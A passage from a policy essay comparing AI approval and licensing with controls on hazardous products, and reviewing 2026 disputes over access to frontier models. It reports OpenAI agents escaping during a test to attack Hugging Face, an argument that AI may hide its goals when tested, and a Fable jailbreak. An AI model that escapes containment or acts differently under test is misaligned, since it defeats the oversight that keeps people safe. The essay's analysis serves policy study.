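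They also reject average human performance as the standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason to compare more than error rates. But a commander with too few translators still has to choose between using a model and waiting a long time, and it would be strange to ignore which leads to fewer wrongful deaths.

The paper, which predates the attack on Hugging Face by more than a year, is less convincing when it treats the dangers of autonomous action as speculative. A military assessor who tested only an agent's intended function would now be ignoring a failure that has happened. The attack doesn't weaken the paper's case for testing each use, but it suggests that the test should include what the model might do beyond its instructions.

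### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, whose models the Defense Department was already using, refused to let the department use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic held to its limits, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Around the same time, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the government proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over all the AI tools it buys.

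The government's case against letting suppliers refuse lawful uses is stronger than its case for the penalty it chose. Congress, the courts and the department's own directives set limits on surveillance and weapons, and the officials who apply those limits answer to an elected president, unlike a private supplier. A supplier that can refuse a lawful use has a kind of veto over military operations, and a disagreement about what its terms mean could arise during one. Armed forces that bought from several suppliers might have to plan around different prohibitions for each.

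Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can infer from legally collected data. The company thought the public rules were too loose, so it was trying to write an operating envelope, or limits on how the models could be used, into a contract. The government answered that the deployer should set those limits.

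In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one. According to the Mondaq article, published that summer, decisions were expected in late summer or autumn.

Whoever is right about the law, a contract is a weak form of setting approval. OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a customer that dislikes one company's limits can turn to another company. A developer may also be unable to see how people use its model on a classified network. But "all lawful purposes" isn't a safety standard either, because it defines what the military may do with a model without establishing whether the model can do it well. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument applies to both sides, since neither a company's terms nor a general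 permission requires evidence that the system works for a given mission.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of AI models before their release. The review lasts up to 30 days and focuses on cyber capabilities, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it cut off access worldwide. The Mondaq article reports that the controls ended on 30 June, and questions how voluntary the review is when the government can impose such controls.

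### The four settings compared

The table covers American practice, and California's in the case of roads.

| Setting | Who approves what | Main evidence | When the system changes | Binding layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | The NRC licenses the plant, and the operator judges smaller changes | The plant's safety analysis and a written evaluation | The operator applies for an amendment if the change meets any of eight criteria | One, on the site |
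| Hospital | The FDA clears devices for an intended use, and the hospital decides whether to use them | The maker's tests, plus local tests if the hospital chooses | The maker follows an agreed plan or applies again | One, on the product, and none specific to medical advice from general chatbots |
| Roads | The maker certifies the vehicle, two state agencies issue permits, and airports admit operators | Compliance with vehicle standards, driving tests and a passenger safety plan | The company asks the DMV before widening the operating conditions | Several, on the vehicle and the setting |
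| Military network | An official authorises the system, and senior officials review most autonomous weapons | Security assessments, and realistic trials for weapons | A significant change can reopen either review | Two for most autonomous weapons, often one for software that advises |

California's rules for self-driving cars come closest to layered approval. The vehicle has to meet a national standard, the company needs permission for the conditions in which it drives, and an airport can still refuse entry. Most autonomous weapons also need two approvals, but the same department carries out both and can waive the senior review. Nuclear plants and hospitals each have only one binding layer. At a nuclear plant, the NRC regulates the site but has no standard for the AI model. The FDA regulates medical AI as a product and lets each hospital decide how to use it on its wards.

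None of the four settings has layered approval of AI in the strict sense, because none requires the underlying model to meet its own standard. The national standard for cars covers the car's brakes and lights, not its AI model. The military may be the first to require such a standard, if Congress's framework becomes a condition of use rather than just another report.

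## Which controls on hazardous products carry over to AI

Regulators already assess some hazardous products, such as fumigants, industrial chemicals, risky medicines and dangerous bacteria, and also control where people use them or who may handle them. Advocates of AI licensing often cite these products as precedents. How well each precedent applies to AI depends largely on whether the developer still holds the only copies of the model.

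### A fumigant for trained users

In the United States, a company generally can't sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The EPA weighs the product's risks against its benefits, assuming that people will follow the label. It also approves the label, and using the product in a way the label forbids breaks federal law. If a pesticide would be too dangerous for untrained people to use even with a good label, the EPA restricts it to *certified applicators* and people they supervise. Most applicators qualify through state programmes.

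Aluminium phosphide is subject to all of these controls. Its tablets react with moisture and release phosphine, a gas that kills rats and insects and can also kill people. A certified applicator must write a fumigation plan for the site, then be present when workers open and apply the product. The label therefore requires a review of the setting, but the applicator does the review, and normally no official approves the result.

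In February 2010, an exterminator in Layton, Utah, put fumigant tablets into rodent burrows beside a family's house. The gas got indoors and killed two young sisters. The label already forbade this treatment within 15 feet of an occupied building. That April, the EPA banned it around homes, schools and hospitals, and increased the minimum distance from other occupied buildings to 100 feet. The EPA could change the rule for every user in the country by changing the label, but it still relied on applicators to obey.

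### A metal coating authorised use by use

The European Union's REACH regulation has an authorisation list for the chemicals that worry regulators most, such as carcinogens. After a cut-off date, companies may use a listed chemical only if the European Commission has authorised that use. An applicant must describe the working conditions and workers' exposure. If the chemical has no known safe level, the applicant must also show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. A supplier can apply on behalf of its customers, who must then follow the authorisation's conditions and notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) of their use.

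Chromium trioxide, which gives metal parts a hard coating, can cause lung cancer in people who inhale it. Its cut-off date was in September 2017. A group of suppliers applied on behalf of plating workshops across Europe, and the Commission granted most of what they asked for in December 2020. The European Parliament challenged the decision, and in April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of it. The court held that the Commission could not make up for serious gaps in the evidence on workers' exposure by telling the companies to supply the data later.

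Workshops that had relied on the suppliers' authorisation would now have to apply for their own. The Commission expected more applications than the system could handle, so it asked ECHA to design a replacement. In April 2025, ECHA proposed a general ban with exemptions for workplaces that keep exposure and emissions below set limits.

A regulator who tried to authorise each use of AI could have the same trouble. One application covering every hospital would contain little about any one ward, but separate applications from every hospital could overwhelm the reviewers. ECHA's solution depends on a quantity each workshop can measure, such as the amount of chromium in the air. For the drug-order system, the nearest equivalent might be the share of wrong doses that get past the pharmacist, which is much harder to measure.

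### An injection with a three-hour wait

Most American pharmacies can dispense most approved medicines. For a few risky ones, the FDA requires a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, which can limit dispensing to certified pharmacies, clinics or hospitals.

Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia that the FDA approved in December 2009, shows how specific the conditions can be. Its active ingredient, olanzapine, also comes in tablets that patients take at home, but after an injection the drug occasionally enters the bloodstream too quickly and leaves the patient delirious or heavily sedated. In trials this happened after fewer than one injection in 1,000, but nobody could predict which one. The FDA therefore required clinics to be certified, have emergency help available, watch each patient for at least three hours and make sure someone accompanied the patient home.

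The product review identified the hazard, and the conditions at the clinic address it. The manufacturer runs the certification programme, and a clinic is certified mainly by enrolling and agreeing to the conditions. The manufacturer can enforce the agreement to some extent because it can stop supplying a clinic. Even so, in 2013 the FDA reported that two patients had died three or four days after an injection, long after the observation period would have ended. It never established whether the injection was responsible.

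The FDA can also remove this kind of control. Pharmacies once had to check that patients taking clozapine, another treatment for schizophrenia, had had a recent blood test. The FDA ended that requirement in 2025 after concluding it was no longer necessary. Regulators would need a similar way to end hospital permits for AI, or hospitals would keep paying for precautions against faults that developers had fixed.

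### Anthrax at two biosafety levels

The US government keeps a list of *select agents*, which are organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. A laboratory that wants to hold one has to register, have the FBI check its staff's backgrounds, and get approval before sending a sample elsewhere. The bacterium that causes anthrax is on the list, but the government exempts the weakened Sterne strain, which vets use to vaccinate livestock.

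*Biosafety levels*, from 1 to 4, describe the precautions for laboratory work, including the equipment, procedures and building. The standard American manual, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, recommends level 2 for testing patients' samples for anthrax. It recommends level 3 for growing the same bacterium in large quantities or doing anything likely to spread it through the air, because that work is more dangerous.

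In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been distributing live anthrax for years. The laboratory had irradiated the samples and certified them as dead, but some spores had survived. Nearly 200 laboratories had received material from these batches, directly or through others, and many had handled it with lighter precautions because they trusted the certificate. There were no known infections. Layered approval of AI could fail in a similar way. If every hospital relaxes its own checks because it trusts a developer's test, one bad test can weaken the protection at all of them.

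### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper that circulated on 17 November 2026, would apply some of these controls to AI in the United States. It would give NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the risk.

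The paper bases its scale on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels, and includes a promise of stronger protections for riskier models. But neither of the original scales grades a material in isolation.

The Energy Department categorizes nuclear facilities by how far the significant consequences of an accident could extend. At a category 1 facility they could reach beyond the site, at category 2 they would stay on the site, and at category 3 they would stay close to the accident. Assessors begin by comparing the facility's radioactive inventory with published thresholds. Under the department's 1992 standard, a building with at least 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was in category 3, and one with at least 900 grams was in category 2. A building with a kilogram would be in category 2, but if the department divided that kilogram equally among 200 independent buildings,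 none of them would reach even category 3.

The categories disregard filters and other safety systems that would reduce a release. In that respect they measure hazard rather than risk, but they measure the hazard of a quantity of material in a particular place. The category also doesn't come with ready-made safeguards, as the November paper implies. The operator has to analyse the particular facility, in more depth where the hazard is greater, and derive the controls from that analysis.

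The nuclear scale relies on an inventory in grams, which has no obvious equivalent for a model. An AI scale that followed it more closely would classify a computing site by which models it could run, how many copies it could run at once, and what they could access. One that followed the biosafety scale more closely would classify the work, so testing an agent's hacking ability without safeguards might need the strictest level, while the same model could draft drug orders at a much lower one.

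NIH assigns organisms themselves to four *risk groups*, mainly according to how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. A laboratory starts from the risk group when choosing a biosafety level, then considers the planned work. The AI hazard levels would be more like risk groups than biosafety levels, and the paper doesn't propose a general way to get from a hazard level to the equivalent of a biosafety level.

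Anthrax also shows why a single risk rating may not be enough. NIH puts it in risk group 2, for diseases that doctors can often treat or prevent, while the select agent rules put it in their top tier because someone could use it as a weapon. A model might similarly need a low rating for accidents and a high one for misuse.

The November paper proposes a check on use in one area, defence. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment, as a new weapon does. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could be liable if they concealed dangers or recklessly ignored warnings. Defence would then have something close to layered approval, while controls at the hospital and the water plant would depend on the model's hazard level.

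### Korzekwa's objections

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Rick Korzekwa, 2023) predates all of these proposals and makes the most direct criticism of the product analogy. It describes a common approach in which a company builds an AI system, someone tests the finished product, and the company either releases it or does more work. This makes sense for a car, because a faulty brake line hardly endangers the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa thinks it fails for advanced AI because testers can't yet tell from a finished system how it will behave after release, and because the system may do harm before release.

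In a simulation of evolution, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that helped digital organisms copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating when they encountered them.

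These organisms had no intentions, but Korzekwa expects that an AI with goals opposed to ours would have a reason to hide those goals during tests. His examples are weak evidence about how often this would happen, since they involve small, simple systems, and one is an anecdote from an online forum. The concern is more concrete now that models such as Mythos 5 reason about whether their targets are real.

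In 2015, the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. European regulators were already preparing on-road emissions tests and made them compulsory for new types of car from 2017. Silent trials on real cases could similarly check how a hospital's AI system behaves outside a test, but they could not do this for catastrophic misuse.

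The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence for Korzekwa's other objection, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, as he had warned AI might. The company has since changed its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out.

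Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require such reviews. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposals of 30 November include compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

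These measures answer part of Korzekwa's objection, although OpenAI still reviews itself. The objection also applies less to some hazardous products than to others. A laboratory has to register before it acquires anthrax, not when it is ready to sell something, and a drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. Korzekwa admits that he is not an expert on product regulation and that similar rules may belong in a wider system. His argument mainly supports starting the checks earlier.

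### The conditions for approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with medicines in more detail. It defines *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Many laws require tests without giving anyone a veto, but adding a veto makes a company test more thoroughly when the regulator is harder to satisfy than the company itself.

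A drug company also has good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it expects to need approval again and its newest drugs usually earn the most. This incentive might be even stronger for AI developers, since they release new models several times a year. But Carpenter and Ezell think several other conditions are missing for AI.

Controls on hazardous products depend partly on the product being clearly defined. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But a customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter its risks. If one version then causes an accident, the regulator may not know which of the others share the fault. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to require AI companies to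 hold federal charters and to get approval before releasing high-risk systems. The proposal has a related gap because it doesn't define "AI company".

Regulators also need a good idea of what could go wrong. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it happens. AI regulators might identify a danger but be unable to estimate its probability, or might not think of it at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in AI models with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before 2008, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against choosing the strictest possible rule just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

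Risks from AI can also spread in ways that most risks from medicines don't. A failed drug is usually shelved and few people would want to steal it, but an unreleased model could be valuable to a thief, and another laboratory might build a similar one. Weak regulation abroad therefore matters more for AI, since a model built there could cause harm anywhere.

Enforcement is difficult even for established regulators. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that, five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Regulators supervise banks much more closely, and American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The embedded examiners described in the November paper would be a new profession.

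In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that one licensing body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also thinks it would concentrate too much power. These objections are stronger against a single AI regulator than against layered approval, in which a medicines regulator could still judge the AI's use in hospitals.

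### What can be saved

Carpenter and Ezell say they haven't shown that approval regulation for AI is impossible. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, as happened with medicines. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Each step depended partly on progress in pharmacology and statistics.

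For AI, the early steps could include registering models, reporting incidents and standardising tests. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might be able to detect unreported projects. Regulators could also publish a clear threshold for when a review applies. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long used key length as such a threshold for encryption, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret.

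The FDA also approves many drugs based on *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that stand in for the result people care about. For example, a shrinking tumour may stand in for longer survival. Capability thresholds are surrogates in much the same way. But a surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices casts doubt on whether the written biology tests do.

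Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in learning by degrees. Crises helped bring about the stricter drug laws, but the first serious AI crisis might be too large to recover from. Their approach is better suited to a tool that misreads drug abbreviations than to a model that could help cause an epidemic. Governments may therefore need the power to veto models like the second before they have good evidence on how to use that power.

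### Where the model runs

Carpenter and Ezell discuss frontier AI as a whole, but the conditions that make product controls work vary with how people get the model. The table compares a model on its developer's computers, a copy on a site's own machines, an open-weight model, and an agent with tools. An agent can run on any of the first three, so its column shows only what the tools change.

| What makes product controls work | Hosted by the developer | On the site's own machines | Open-weight | Agent with tools |
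|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed composition | Only if the developer freezes a version | Yes, until the site installs an update | The original is fixed, but anyone can alter a copy | The tools and stored information may change even if the model doesn't |
| Physical custody | Yes, if security holds | Shared with the site | No | The agent may act on other people's machines |
| Traceable units | Accounts and requests are traceable | Official copies are, stolen ones aren't | No | Only with good logs |
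| Known exposure | The developer sees requests but not the checks on the ward | The site can find out | No | Hard to limit once the agent is online |
| Local harm | A shared fault can affect every customer | Mostly, for ordinary errors | No | Only while containment works |
| Identifiable users | Yes, if the developer checks identities | Usually the site's staff | No | Usually the person who started it, unless other people can instruct it |

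A hosted model can be easier to control than a physical product. A chemical company can't make a drum of chromium trioxide disappear after delivering it, but a developer can withdraw its model from everyone at once. Anthropic did this under the export controls of June 2026, in what De Mooy describes as a nineteen-day shutdown.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI-enabled terrorism, makes the same distinction between hosted and open-weight models in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He says a developer that controls all access to a model can combine safety training, filters and user monitoring to make it very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly. He expects a major attack with AI to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted one whose developer neglected its safeguards.

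Custody of a hosted model depends on computer security instead of locks and fences. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect a model's weights from organised criminals and disloyal employees, and says companies could put them in place over six to twelve months. These controls are the closest match to the rules for storing dangerous pathogens, but they are weaker in one way, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing.

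Tracing an agent's actions can be slow even for its developer. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. By contrast, a pesticide inspector who finds a dead crop can start by checking the neighbouring fields.

### A verdict on each control

The control on medicines carries over most directly, at least for hosted models. A developer could serve a dangerous model only to certified hospitals and laboratories, require particular precautions, and cut off any that ignored them. Restricted release of AI models already works in a similar way. If a hospital holds its own copy, the developer can't simply stop the supply, so an inspector has to take over that part of the enforcement. The control fails for open-weight models because users can run them without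 going through a supplier.

Biosafety levels also carry over, as long as they still grade the work being done. Developers' laboratories are the best place to start because they have known locations, identifiable staff and some of the most dangerous experiments. The level could depend on what the agents can do, what they could reach if they escaped, and which safeguards are off. OpenAI's new stages are similar, but an outside body would have to set the levels and inspect them for the control to be the same.

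The binding label carries over, but it has to belong to a system with a stated purpose, such as drafting drug orders, because a label can't list everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, although this duty doesn't apply yet. Unlike the maker of a fumigant, who can't build in a limit on how close to a house it is used, an AI supplier can also build some of the label's conditions into the software. For example, a drug-order system could block orders for children.

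Registration needs a rule about updates. The EPA can ask for a new application when a manufacturer changes a pesticide's formula, but hosted models change too often for a regulator to review every change. Predetermined change plans, which the FDA accepts for medical devices, are one possible answer. For an open-weight model, a regulator can use registration only to decide whether the developer may publish the weights.

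OpenAI's vetting of security professionals who want its models' fuller cyber capabilities is a partial equivalent of certifying pesticide applicators. Training might also help ordinary users recognise wrong answers. But a fumigator's certificate assumes that she does the fumigating herself. Someone certified to use an AI agent may only start the work and look at the result, so the certificate would have to test whether she can supervise the agent and stop it in time.

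Authorising each use separately does not work as a general rule for all uses, for the reasons seen in the chromium case. It could still work for a short list of sensitive uses, such as letting an agent adjust the chlorine valve without an operator's consent. Common limits would then cover other settings, as ECHA proposes for the plating workshops, once researchers know what to measure.

The select agent list would have to change more to cover AI. Officials can list the anthrax bacterium by name and exempt one harmless strain, but they would have to list AI models by capability. A list of named models would be out of date within months, and a small amount of further training could make an exempt model dangerous. Registration and background checks could apply to companies that hold the weights of models with the listed capabilities. Approval for each transfer stops working when someone publishes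 the weights, because nobody can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

The nuclear categories don't work for AI in their present form, because AI has no inventory of material to compare with a threshold. Assessors could still use the underlying method, which is to ask what the worst plausible outcome would be if the safeguards failed, and to require deeper analysis where that outcome is worse. They would have to ask this about a model in a particular setting, as the Energy Department does about plutonium.

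Strict liability, which applies to explosives, is a control that doesn't depend on testing the product. Under American law, a company that blasts with dynamite is generally liable for the harm it causes even if it took care. Porcaro would apply the same rule to advanced AI, and might hold the user and the company that hosts the model jointly responsible. The rule could carry over to hosted models and to agents whose operators are known, and courts wouldn't have to decide what careful AI development looks like. It fails when nobody can find the person responsible or when that person can't pay for all the damage, and the dangers that most worry supporters of a model standard could involve both problems.

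## Who can decide where a powerful model may be used

Under strict liability, a company decides for itself whether a use is worth the risk. With permits, someone has to grant permission, which could be the developer, a government or the organisation that runs the site. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all chose who could use the most capable American models, so there is now some evidence about how developers and governments handle this role.

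### What each judge knows and gains

Take the hospital that wants to use AI to draft drug orders.

| | What it knows | What it can do | What it gains from saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's test results and, if it hosts the model, the hospital's requests | Withdraw the model, unless the hospital holds a copy | Revenue |
| Government | Accidents at other hospitals, if they have to report them, and intelligence about attackers | Fine, suspend or prosecute, within the law | Economic growth, and influence over developers |
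| Hospital | Who checks the orders, and how busy they are | Change the staffing or switch the system off | Lower costs and faster work |

The hospital has little reason to worry about harm elsewhere, and the developer loses a sale by refusing. An official has a weaker financial interest but can be too cautious, because the public will blame her for a death caused by a system she approved and will rarely notice the patients a delayed system would have helped.

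Governments can also gain from attaching conditions to approval. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warned in May 2026 that if the White House vets models before release, it controls the developers' revenue and can extract concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what the models may produce.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to repair their own code and open-source code before attackers had a similar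 model.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

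These are sensible criteria for a scarce and dangerous tool, but a private company was deciding whose software would get protection first. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this work. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. The project had reached about 200 organisations, perhaps one in a thousand of those who would need the tools.

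### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June Anthropic offered the successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders, while only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as "the same underlying model".

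The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted fields. On one set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and users had complained that the original Fable's safeguards were too broad.

Fable and Mythos are different systems built on one model, so a regulator who could only rule on the model would have to approve both or reject both. OpenAI also treated uses of one model differently when it released GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

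In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can't talk to the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack, and a person has to approve each repair. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model. Releasing the model this way comes closer to approving a use than Glasswing did, because the software enforces some of the conditions.

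On 6 October Anthropic expanded its vetting programme for security professionals to three tiers, and teams now apply for the level of access that suits their work. The company has a separate programme for life scientists. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

### What approving the user leaves unchecked

Vetting users guards against misuse, but it does much less to prevent accidents. Suppose the hospital passes Anthropic's vetting and uses Mythos to scan its software. Anthropic has good reason to think the hospital is genuine and can keep thieves out, but it has learned nothing about the pharmacist. If the hospital then wanted the model to draft drug orders, the earlier approval would be no evidence that this was safe.

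The approved task can also go wrong. At the water plant, a suggested repair might close a security hole in the chlorine valve's software but make the valve respond too slowly. The person who has to approve the repair may not understand valves or have a spare controller to test it on.

The public version, Fable, involves even less scrutiny. The hospital could build its drug-order system on Fable without joining a vetting programme, because Fable's filters cover dangerous subjects such as hacking, not wrong doses. By contrast, a small water company with careful operators but no security team might struggle to qualify for Mythos.

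### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design the government's voluntary review of frontier models. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing.

The agencies first had to create a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. They can then jointly select "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under a separate part of the order, officials must help operators such as rural hospitals,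 community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days, and the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, the order might not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but could coach a novice in making a pathogen.

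The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority to require one, but the statement doesn't ban licensing, and the order elsewhere preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The government used one of those other powers on 12 June, when it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

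The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all frontier model releases.

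Outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was justified, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back. FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which fits Anthropic's account of its safeguards but doesn't show that the particular technique was harmless.

O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, was available before the one with stronger safeguards, which makes sense only if officials trusted the users more than the filters.

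The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days. De Mooy notes that hospitals, banks and universities discovered without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on. A hospital's safety case would therefore need to cover the sudden loss of the model, even if the model had caused no problems on its wards.

### From voluntary review to approved customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers on 26 June, at the government's request. O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve the customers, but in its announcement OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved the wider release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has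 Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

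Critics on both left and right call this licensing. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only", since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. A developer can still refuse to take part, but it would risk a suspension that could harm it far more than a month's delay.

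The secrecy adds to the pressure. In the newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir points out that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. hightechir adds that the framework could instead become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to use it.

### Criteria that nobody outside can read

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Large companies had read the rules by September, while open-source developers had largely been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was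 still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public didn't know.

Some secrecy is defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. De Mooy accepts this but still wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a maximum length for the review and the possible outcomes.

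She would also let the model go ahead by default when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. A developer who is refused would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. She wants published criteria for the list of approved organisations, which had about 100 members in early August. Without published criteria, smaller companies and researchers can't know what they would have to change to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that businesses were eager to join the list but that nobody outside the administration understood how it worked.

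Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party, but not the other, early access to a model before an election. The Center has no evidence that this has happened. But the government had been fighting Anthropic in court before it suspended the company's models, and without published standards Anthropic can't show that a rival would have been treated the same way.

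The government may also lack the staff to judge well. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people it quotes fear political interference, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

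### Uses that never reach the public

A review triggered by release can't cover a model that its developer keeps for itself. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no list of trusted customers would have included them. The public also can't see military use on a classified network or a developer's use of one model to build the next.

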